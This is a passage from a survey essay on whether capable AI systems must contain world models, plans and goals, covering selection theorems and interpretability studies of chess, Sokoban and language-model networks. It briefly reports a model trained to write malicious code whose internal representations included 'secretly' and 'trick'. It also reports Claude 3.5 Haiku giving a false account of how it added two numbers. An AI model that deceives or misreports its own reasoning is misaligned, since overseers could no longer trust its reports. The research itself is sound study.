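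Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can choose how actions affect the environment needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover an optimal agent's reward function, apart from its scale and the possibility that the reward is constant. For agents whose choices follow the maximum-entropy model, Cao and colleagues showed that observing behaviour under the same rewards in sufficiently different environments is enough to determine those rewards up to a constant. Observing the agent under two different values of γ also works. In the gym example, we might compare how the person behaves when they care a lot about the future with how they behave when they care only about today.

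These theorems rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses, so they do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A diner with reversed preferences who always chose what they least preferred would pass every test that a rational diner passes. Interventions therefore rule out many possible goals, but only once we have decided what counts as a mistake.

### Which views survive if agency is relative

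The view that agency is a useful description fits easily with the relativity claim, because it already involves comparing descriptions. The causal view is also compatible with the claim, since Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition is relative to a choice of variables. Once someone has chosen the variables, experiments determine which of them are decisions.

The internal view is defensible if we drop the claim that a sharp line separates agents from other systems. Whether a maze program compares routes or looks up a stored answer is a fact about the program, whatever goal we attribute to it. But an observer still has to decide what counts as part of the program and how much a part must predict to count as a world model.

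Dependence on a frame would be a more serious problem for the view that an agent is a computation. In the prisoner's dilemma between two copies, the case for cooperating depends on whether both machines run the same function. If that depended on an arbitrary choice of frame, the right decision would too. Kosoy and Appel's agent needs no boundary, but it needs hypotheses about how the physical world depends on computations. Its dependence on these hypotheses is a milder form of relativity, because it can test them against evidence.

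Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent determines its own boundary and norms, which conflicts with the claim. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats their argument that a boundary drawn by an outside agent leads to an infinite regress. But a frame does not have to be an agent. The passenger moves at a certain speed relative to the ground whether or not anyone measures it, and a boundary might likewise be relative to a set of variables that nobody has chosen.

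A better defence is that Abel and colleagues discuss systems mainly in terms of inputs and outputs, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues rely on which processes produce and maintain one another. That is a question about chemistry, and its answer does not depend on what an observer finds useful. It is unclear, however, whether self-production gives every agent a single boundary, because each cell in a human body maintains itself inside a body that also maintains itself.

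## Whether capable behaviour requires agent-like structure

The wall-following rule gets out of the maze without planning, so success at one task is weak evidence of agent-like structure. Reaching a certain standard of performance would be much better evidence if no system could reach it without a world model. Several theorems are attempts to establish such a standard by deriving what information a system must contain if it does well at a range of tasks. Wentworth calls results of this kind selection theorems, since a process that selects systems for their performance will also select whatever that performance requires.

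### The good regulator theorem

The first attempt was the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe a regulator that responds to the state *S* of a system with an action *R*. The state and the action together determine an outcome *Z*. A thermostat might respond to the temperature outdoors by turning on the heating or the air conditioning, and the outcome would be the temperature indoors. The regulator succeeds to the extent that it keeps the outcome predictable, which means minimising the entropy

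*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, even for a thermostat that always heats the room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit. Low entropy is therefore at most part of what we want from a regulator.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* illustrates the proof with three equally likely states. In two of them the regulator always produces the same outcome, and in the third it tosses a coin between that outcome and another. The first outcome occurs five times in six, so the entropy of the outcomes is 0.65 bits. The regulator could reduce this to zero by always producing the first outcome. In general, if a regulator produces different outcomes in the same state, it can lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It might still choose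 at random between actions that lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the action is a fixed function of the state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

Conant and Ashby concluded that the simplest optimal regulator is a model of the system, because its actions are a function *h* of the system's states. Regulating a system would then require making a model of it, and a brain that keeps its owner alive efficiently would have to model its surroundings.

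The conclusion does not follow in any ordinary sense of "model", because *h* can be any function. In a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees all year, the best and simplest regulator does nothing. It takes the same action in every state, so it counts as a model under the theorem, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The proof also lets the regulator observe the system's state directly. As *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out, a regulator that merely copied its input would therefore count as a model too.

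In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives data about the system, stores some of the information, and only then learns which of many possible tasks it faces. For example, someone reads a barometer in the morning and in the afternoon must accept or refuse a bet on rain, at odds announced only then. If the odds were always even, the person would only need to remember whether rain was more likely than not. But if the odds could be anything, any two different chances of rain would call for different choices at some odds, so the person would have to remember the chance itself. Wentworth proves that if the tasks are varied enough to require different actions for any two probability distributions the data might support, a regulator that acts optimally and stores as little as possible must store exactly the distribution that its data supports, in some encoding.

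The storage condition is essential because, with unlimited memory, the person could write down the barometer reading and look up the right answer in a table later. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) instead proves that every good regulator has a model but allows the model to be trivial, which accounts for cases like the cellar.

### Adapting to a changed environment

Real agents are rarely optimal, so a theorem is more useful if it derives a model from imperfect performance. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved such a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. It applies to agents that continue to do well after interventions on their environment, which Kenton and colleagues also require of an agent. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which intervention has taken place and that the investigator knows the agent's utility function.

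An agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and should carry one if the chance of rain is above one half. An experimenter makes it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If rain has a natural probability *p*, its total probability is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. An agent that starts carrying the umbrella when *q* reaches 0.375 must be responding to a natural probability of 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The experimenter can then repeat the test after forcing clouds to gather, or after pushing down the needle of the barometer. If the first change moves the switching point and the second does not, the experimenter can infer from the agent's choices that clouds cause rain and barometers do not. A record of past weather alone could not show this, because both clouds and low readings usually come before rain.

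Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent acts optimally after every intervention of this kind, its policies determine the whole causal graph of the variables that influence its utility, along with their probabilities. If its expected utility falls short of the optimum by up to δ, the policies determine an approximate model. This model may lack weak causal connections, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep the shortfall small. They tested the recovery procedure by reconstructing causal graphs from agents' policies in 1,000 simulated random environments with two hidden variables.

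The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require a coincidence, such as a variable that changes how widely another one varies but never changes the agent's expected utility. More importantly, the theorem requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment. It can cover a decision about carrying an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather, but not a robot's movements through a maze, which change what it faces next. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

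### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt then worked with David Abel and Alexis Bellot on *General agents contain world models*, which considers an agent whose goals vary while its environment stays the same. The agent is the goal-conditioned policy described earlier. Its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable on every goal up to depth *n*, where depth is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in order. The environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent observes the state fully and never acts at random. A world model here is an estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every combination of the three.

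The proof extracts each probability from the agent's choice between two incompatible goals. The mouse on the icy floor ends up on the right with probability 0.75 when it chooses to go right. Suppose it can always return to the middle square, and its task is to try going right 20 times and end up there either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. The table shows the better choice for four values of *r*. The margin is the distance between the chance in the second column and one half.

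| *r* | Chance of at most *r* | Better choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.21 | More than 13 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.38 | More than 14 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.59 | At most 15 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.77 | At most 16 | 0.27 |

An optimal mouse switches from "more than" to "at most" when *r* reaches 15, so we estimate 15/20, or 0.75. We can therefore learn how slippery the floor is from the mouse's first actions alone. A less competent mouse may switch at the wrong point. If δ is 0.3, it could still choose "more than 15", because that option's chance of success, 0.41, is just over 70 per cent of the better option's. We would then see the switch at 16 and estimate 0.80.

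For any agent that meets the conditions, the estimate *P̂* satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.75, the failure rate δ is 0.1 and the depth *n* is 100, the error is at most 0.065. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. With δ at 0.9 and *n* at 10,000, the limit is about 0.02, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate on such long tasks must still have an accurate model. But the agent does not have to know much about rare events. If *P* is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 100, the limit is 0.005, about five times the probability.

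The theorem requires goals with more than one step, and Richens and colleagues prove that this requirement cannot be dropped. To end up on the right at the next step, the mouse only needs to know which direction is more likely to take it there. Its choice would be the same whether that direction worked 51 or 99 per cent of the time. An agent that pursues only immediate results can therefore be optimal without containing any information that narrows down the individual probabilities. For longer goals, the agent must compare the chances of whole sequences of steps, which depend on how likely each step is.

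A policy for one goal also reveals much less about the environment than a policy for many goals. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, there are 5<sup>20</sup> ways to assign one action to each state, so learning which of these an agent follows can provide at most about 46 bits of information about the environment's 1,900 independent transition probabilities. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) assumes we initially know nothing about the environment and calculates how much we learn by finding out that a particular policy is optimal for a given reward. It makes no claim about the form in which an agent holds this information.

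Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment of that size. They trained agents on records of random movement, using longer records to make the agents more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on worst-case performance. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover a model, at least in small environments.

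Handling new goals requires less knowledge than handling changes to the environment. An agent that perfectly predicts the next state of two features can plan for any goal, even if it doesn't know which feature causes the other. If someone intervenes on one of the features, the agent also needs to know the causal relationship.

### Prediction as a bet

The evidence from those agents leaves open whether average performance is also enough in theory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the result that assumes only low average regret and allows the agent to act at random. The proof treats each choice between two options as a bet.

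Suppose the agent can bet left or right, with chances of success *u*<sub>L</sub> and *u*<sub>R</sub>. If it bets left with probability *q*, its overall chance of success is

*V* = *q* *u*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *q*) *u*<sub>R</sub>

Its regret is δ = 1 − *V*/*V*\*, where *V*\* is the chance of success of the better bet. The wrong-action mass, *w*, is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. In an either-or test, exactly one of the two bets must come true, so their chances add up to 1. If the margin *m* is the distance of either chance from one half, the better bet succeeds with probability ½ + *m* and the worse one with probability ½ − *m*. Each unit of wrong-action mass therefore costs 2*m* in success, and dividing by *V*\* gives

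δ = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

With a margin of 0.25, the fraction is 1/1.5, or two thirds. A regret of 0.10 then implies a wrong-action mass of 0.15, since betting correctly 85 per cent of the time succeeds with probability 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675, which is 90 per cent of 0.75. With a margin of 0.01, an agent that always made the worse bet would have a regret of only about 0.04. Regret therefore constrains what an agent does on clear bets but not on nearly even ones.

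Nayebi deals with this by choosing a threshold γ and counting only bets whose margin is at least γ. In the table for the mouse, a threshold of 0.25 excludes the bets at 14 and 15. As the number of trials *n* grows, the number of nearly even bets grows only as fast as √*n*, so their share of all the bets falls. The probability estimate comes from adding up how often the agent bets on "more than" across all the values of *r*, subtracting one half, and dividing by *n*. Its average error over all transitions is at most

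*t*/√*n* + δ̄/*c* + a term proportional to 1/*n*

where δ̄ is the average regret, *t* = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and *c* = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

If γ is 0.25, *t* is √3, or 1.73, and *c* is two thirds. With an average regret of 0.05 and a depth of 100, the bound is 0.173 + 0.075, or about 0.25, plus a small term that the proof puts at about 3.6/*n*, or 0.036. At a depth of 10,000, the bound is 0.017 + 0.075, or about 0.09, and the small term is negligible. Most of this bound comes from the regret, which greater depth cannot reduce. An average regret of 0.05 allows the agent to lose some bets outright at any depth, whereas the worst-case condition in *General agents contain world models* does not.

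These numbers are not very impressive, because the average covers every possible transition and most transitions are unlikely. In an environment with 20 states, the average transition probability is 0.05, so guessing zero for every transition gives an average error of 0.05. An agent that always bet on "at most *r*" would know nothing about its environment, yet its average regret on long tests would be roughly 0.05 or less. The good regulator theorem has a similar weakness, since a constant policy can satisfy it too. To derive a substantial model, we need either a much lower average regret or a set of tests in which neither bet is nearly always right. Nayebi makes the second assumption for environments that the agent can't fully observe.

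### Why counterfactuals remain out of reach

A model recovered in this way can predict what an action will do, but it cannot generally determine what a different action would have done on the same occasion. Nayebi shows this with two environments in which a hidden coin toss determines whether the next state is 0 or 1. In the first, the next state is the result of the toss, whatever the agent does. In the second, the next state is the result of the toss if the agent takes action A, and the opposite if it takes action B.

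Both actions lead to 1 half the time in both environments, so an agent needs the same policy in each. But if the agent takes action A and sees 1, action B would have produced 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. No test of how well the agent reaches future states can reveal which result B would have produced. This problem doesn't arise in a deterministic environment, where each action has a fixed effect. In a stochastic environment, a recovered model may be good enough for planning but not for deciding whether the agent's action made a difference to what happened.

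### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the worst-case assumption but drops the requirement that the agent be deterministic. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent allowed a higher rate could toss a fair coin before every either-or task, and its choices would reveal nothing. For any fixed rate below one half, the error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, though the bound is looser than for deterministic agents.

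Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. In the original test, a goal such as "at most 15 of 20" covers a huge number of sequences. In the simpler test, the agent chooses between two sequences, such as one success and several failures in a row. If an optimal agent chooses seven failures over one success, but one success over eight failures, the probability of success must be between about 0.19 and 0.20. The number of goals the agent must handle grows exponentially with depth, rather than doubly exponentially as in the original test.

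Cifuentes extends the result to hidden states and proves that it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This seems to mean that an agent could have an accurate model of a world it can't see. The result holds because the goals refer to the real states. With no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will eventually complete the required trials, so it doesn't need to navigate. It does need to know the relevant probability to make its first choice, and the theorem assumes that it chooses well. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

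Nayebi avoids this oddity by testing predictions of future observations. The agent has a memory, and two different histories may leave it with the same latest observation, as when two identical corridors lead to different rooms. If the memory does not distinguish the two histories, the agent must bet the same way in both. When they call for opposite bets with margins of at least γ, it must do badly in at least one. The average regret over pairs of histories with the same latest observation is therefore at least *c*/2 times the probability that a randomly chosen pair and test produce such a conflict. If γ is 0.25 and that probability is 30 per cent, the average regret must be at least 0.10.

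As in the barometer example, bets at even odds are not enough to recover the agent's exact predictions, because an optimal agent would bet on the likelier result whether its chance was 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error in the recovered predictions is at most 0.15.

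*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out that the earlier theorems give the agent a label for its task or its changed environment and recover the model by varying that label. An agent without such a label has to work out its situation from its own experience, so any information about the environment must be in its memory.

### Competence in some places but not others

The theorem about general agents assumes that the agent meets a minimum standard on every goal up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent cannot maintain such a standard at all depths if its policy is deterministic and responds only to the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is some goal on which such an agent does worse than that rate allows. Small disadvantages can compound over a long task. If an agent is 99 per cent as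 likely as the best policy to succeed at each of 500 independent steps, it is less than 1 per cent as likely to complete them all.

This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which needs a guarantee only up to a fixed depth. It leaves open whether an imperfect agent with a memory could maintain the standard. But it makes uniform competence an unrealistic assumption for very long tasks. A single difficult part of the environment can also ruin a worst-case guarantee, even if the agent rarely goes there.

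Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below one half, the error for that transition is at most

1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ)

For a probability of 0.75, a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 0.01, this is 0.007, whereas the earlier bound is 0.062. However, the procedure needs the true probability, or a reliable estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass. It can therefore be used to audit an agent's model but not to discover an unknown environment.

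In one experiment, an agent moved through a maze of 625 squares. It took nearly optimal routes when the key and the door it had to reach were at transitions that had passed the check, but often got stuck in loops when its targets were at transitions that had failed. The agents in these experiments planned with a model that the experimenters had built from limited data, so the results support the checking procedure but are not evidence that capable agents need a model. Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the environment that would make its behaviour competent if the model were true. Someone who assumed the agent was competent might therefore attribute the wrong model to it.

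### A recoverable model and a model in use

Richens and colleagues give good reason to think that the recovery algorithm does not supply the model itself. The same algorithm works for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions, and its only information about the environment comes from the policy. The recovered model must also match the real environment, unlike the beliefs in older theorems such as Leonard Savage's. Those theorems prove only that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had beliefs, and one can assign beliefs of that kind even to an agent that moves at random.

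But different programs can implement the same policy. A lookup table of a planner's answers makes the same choices as the planner in every either-or test, so the algorithm extracts the same model from both. If a world model is any information from which we can predict the effects of actions, the table contains one, even though it computes no predictions when it runs.

Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, which is right if it means that designers cannot avoid acquiring the information. But it does not follow that every general agent has a component that simulates its environment.

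A limit on program length, like Altair's, would rule out the table, but the theorems about general agents include no such limit. Even with one, Flint's program, which never stores an overall model, could still pass the tests. Nayebi's theorem about memory comes closer to showing that internal structure is necessary, because it requires the agent's internal states to differ when the correct predictions differ. But a complete transcript of past observations would also meet this requirement, since different histories have different transcripts. Nayebi also derives a form of modularity, but the proof shows only that memory must preserve the distinctions needed for each group of tasks. A single undivided memory could do this, so the result does not establish the separate modules that Wentworth hoped to find.

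Another theorem does reach a conclusion about the program, by considering an environment that gains new states and goals without limit. In any one finite environment, a large enough lookup table can come as close as we like to the best performance, so performance alone cannot rule out a table. But as the environment grows, a finite table runs out of entries and falls back on a default action. Its total number of successes then grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action. A policy whose successes grow faster than those of every such default policy therefore cannot be a finite table.

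The theorem assumes that a finite automaton produces the policy. It reads the history and the goal as a string of symbols, changes state with each symbol, and outputs an action at the end. Since the policy is not a finite table, at least two actions must each be the output for infinitely many strings. An automaton with finitely many states can do this only by returning to earlier states, so it must contain loops. There must be at least two, one for each action, if a single circuit through two states with different outputs counts as two. Loops let a program give the same output for infinitely many inputs that share a pattern, which a finite table cannot do. But having loops is a much weaker property than having a world model, since even an automaton that goes left after an even number of symbols and right after an odd number has them.

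None of these theorems shows that a system searches for plans or represents a goal. In the theorem about general agents, the goal is an input, so the agent must respond to it but need not have a goal of its own. In the theorem about causal models, the investigator knows the utility function, which may not exist inside the agent. The theorems therefore support only the first of the three parts of agent-like structure, and only as information that the policy contains. To find out whether a system uses that information, we would have to alter the part of the program that seems to hold it and check whether the system's choices change to match.

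## What has been found inside trained neural networks

Researchers have altered trained networks in this way and recorded how the networks' choices changed. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. Most of the networks below are transformers, which keep separate activations for each part of the input. In a language model, the parts are words or word fragments, called tokens. Components called attention heads copy information from one part's activations to another's.

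Probing means training a simple classifier to read some fact, such as a future move, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. To find out whether it does, researchers can delete activations (ablation), replace them with activations from a run on a different input (patching), or add a chosen pattern to them (steering), and check whether the output changes.

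### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A study of rhyming couplets shows that the two kinds of evidence can differ widely. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. The models came from the openly available Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and had up to 70 billion weights.

Ma and Rui trained probes on the activations at the line break to predict the rhyming word, which the model wrote about eight tokens later. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first token of the new line, even though that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

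This evidence suggests that all three of the largest models settle on a rhyme before starting the second line, but patching supported this only for Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the layer where this worked best, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two switched only when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, so they must have been drawing on that word while writing and making almost no use of the information at the line break.

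In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads do most of the copying of the rhyme to the line break. Replacing only what these heads carried produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the full effect of 63 per cent. The experiment used only five pairs of couplets, and the confidence interval for the full effect runs from 48 to 78 per cent. It also measured only the rhyme, though a plan should influence the words leading up to the rhyme as well.

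Researchers at Anthropic found an influence of this kind in 2025. According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, they found activations corresponding to "rabbit". When they suppressed these, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the middle of the line as well as its ending. In 25 other poems, they added a pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

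Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used these two effects to define planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct article here is "an" because the next word is "accountant". Only the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, and the smallest always wrote "a".

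Hanna and Ameisen then broke the activations down into features, each of which responds to roughly one concept. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in models that had got it wrong, but amplifying random features did not help.

Couplets gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhymes. But the lines written under steering did not lead towards the new rhyme. When the last word was removed from each line, a steered model was just as likely to add the new rhyme to the original line as to the line it had written under steering. In most cases, features that mark the approaching end of a line caused the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first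 line. This resembles the wall-following rule in the maze, which responds to the current square and usually reaches the right place.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights and reached the more favourable conclusion that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion weights. Steering a single token changed the rhyme in nearly all of the models. The researchers also hid the first line, removed the last word of the second, and had each model complete what was left. In every model, the completions fitted the original rhyme more often than expected by chance.

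These studies differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Maar and colleagues steered the model at whichever positions worked best, including the last word of the first line, where changing the activations may only change which word the model rhymes with. A model can also write a line that leads up to its rhyme by planning only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen occasionally found features for this kind of short-range planning, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". The evidence for planning a whole line in advance still comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

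### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess puzzles allow a stricter test, because the best sequence of moves is known. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They left out the engine's search program, which tries out moves, and had the network choose a move in a single pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version of it did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4.

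If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the later rook move. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could replace the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. Across the puzzles, doing this at the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

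One attention head often carries this information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Deleting a single entry in that head, out of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when applied to a network with random weights. The interventions make it unlikely that the network registers h4 as a good square for the rook but chooses the knight move for some other reason, a possibility the probe alone would not rule out.

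Search requires comparing alternatives, so looking ahead along one line of play is not enough. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network processes several lines of play and positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the current position.

A network may also compute a good plan without acting on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first in an intermediate layer, but the final layers replaced it with another. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, since patching and ablation had much the same effects as before.

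The later layers favoured safer moves. The network found and then dropped the solutions to some puzzles, and 57 per cent of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of those it solved. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of a separate set of puzzles whose solutions it had dropped. On 10,000 general puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

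These results complicate the internal view because finding a planner inside a system is not enough to show that the planner controls what the system does. The chess network contains something like a planner, but its move is a compromise between the planner's result and a learned preference for safe play.

### Plans that form and change in Sokoban

The best evidence that training can produce a planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the game by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The network runs its layers three times before each move and carries its activations forward from one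 move to the next.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a map of the player's future route. As the network ran, routes on the map grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and in some cases a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked.

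To test whether the map controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally uses the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

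| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, probe's patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In the interventions, changing the map changed the route, so a probe that predicts the route well is not just detecting a by-product of the network's decisions. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the map predicted the player's later moves more accurately. During training, the ability to solve more levels with extra time appeared together with the map.

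This is close to what the internal view requires, since the network predicts where boxes will go, constructs routes and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates routes is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but these tests also used small worlds with fixed rules.

### Representations of what a model values

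The chess and Sokoban experiments do not isolate a representation of the goal. The goal is the same in every game, so a network could have it built into the way it forms plans without representing it separately. A language model has to serve different purposes at different times, so it is a better place to look for a separate representation of the goal.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, it calculates the average effect of a small change in the activations *h* on the final layer:

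*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> ]

The average covers a thousand texts and, within each text, every token *t* paired with every token *t*′ from *t* onwards. Combining *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> with the step that converts final activations into words gives a list of words that the activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". A model could still write fluently when these representations were suppressed, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

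Such a list is only correlational evidence of a goal, but one experiment tested for causation. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active as it worked. Ablating these representations removed most of the improvement, so they helped cause it. However, they may not play the role that values have in the internal view. On that view, an agent predicts the outcomes of its options and ranks them, whereas a representation of honesty might simply trigger honest habits.

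### Collections of shallow rules

Other findings suggest that much of what networks do is a patchwork of separate methods. The Anthropic researchers who studied rhymes also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a memorised table of single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

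The model used the memorised table for more than sums. The same entry was active when the model predicted a journal's year of publication from its volume number in a list of academic references. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A simple rule can therefore contribute to many tasks if other parts of the network give it the right inputs.

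A March 2026 post on an online forum extends this picture to whole language models. It describes a model as a very large lookup table whose entries are circuits, or small computations of limited depth, rather than answers. Another shallow computation selects the circuits that suit the current text, and each circuit can use what others have written. The post uses this to explain why language models had become so capable without pursuing goals relentlessly, as many people had expected capable AI to do. The models often seemed to try one strategy after another without using the details of each failure to work out a better one. If this description is right, most of the optimisation may have happened in training, as Garrabrant's conjecture allows. The post relies on impressions of how models behave, not on experiments.

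*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished draft from 2026, makes the more specific prediction that a language model succeeds at a task only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. A model should therefore be far better at chess than at "chmess", which is chess with slightly different rules. The draft gives no results for chmess. Under the theory, a model can also succeed at a rare task by splitting it into common ones, such as multiplying two numbers and naming the capital of Bolivia. This makes the theory hard to test, because most new tasks can be divided into familiar steps.

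Some direct evidence points to fragmentation. The frozen model that often predicted movement through a closed gate under an unfamiliar rule had learned to predict many other effects correctly. Hanna and Ameisen found that smaller Qwen-3 models could compute that one dog was left but did not use that result to choose the verb, and so wrote "there are 1 dog". A single general-purpose planner would probably not fail in this way. They conclude that planning develops piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for separate tasks, and that training favours the mechanisms that improve prediction most.

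But a shallow circuit can still plan. The chess network has only 15 layers, so its look-ahead is a shallow computation. Limited depth restricts how many steps a network can carry out in one pass, and so how far ahead it can look, but those steps can include predicting the consequences of a move.

### One pass and an extended run

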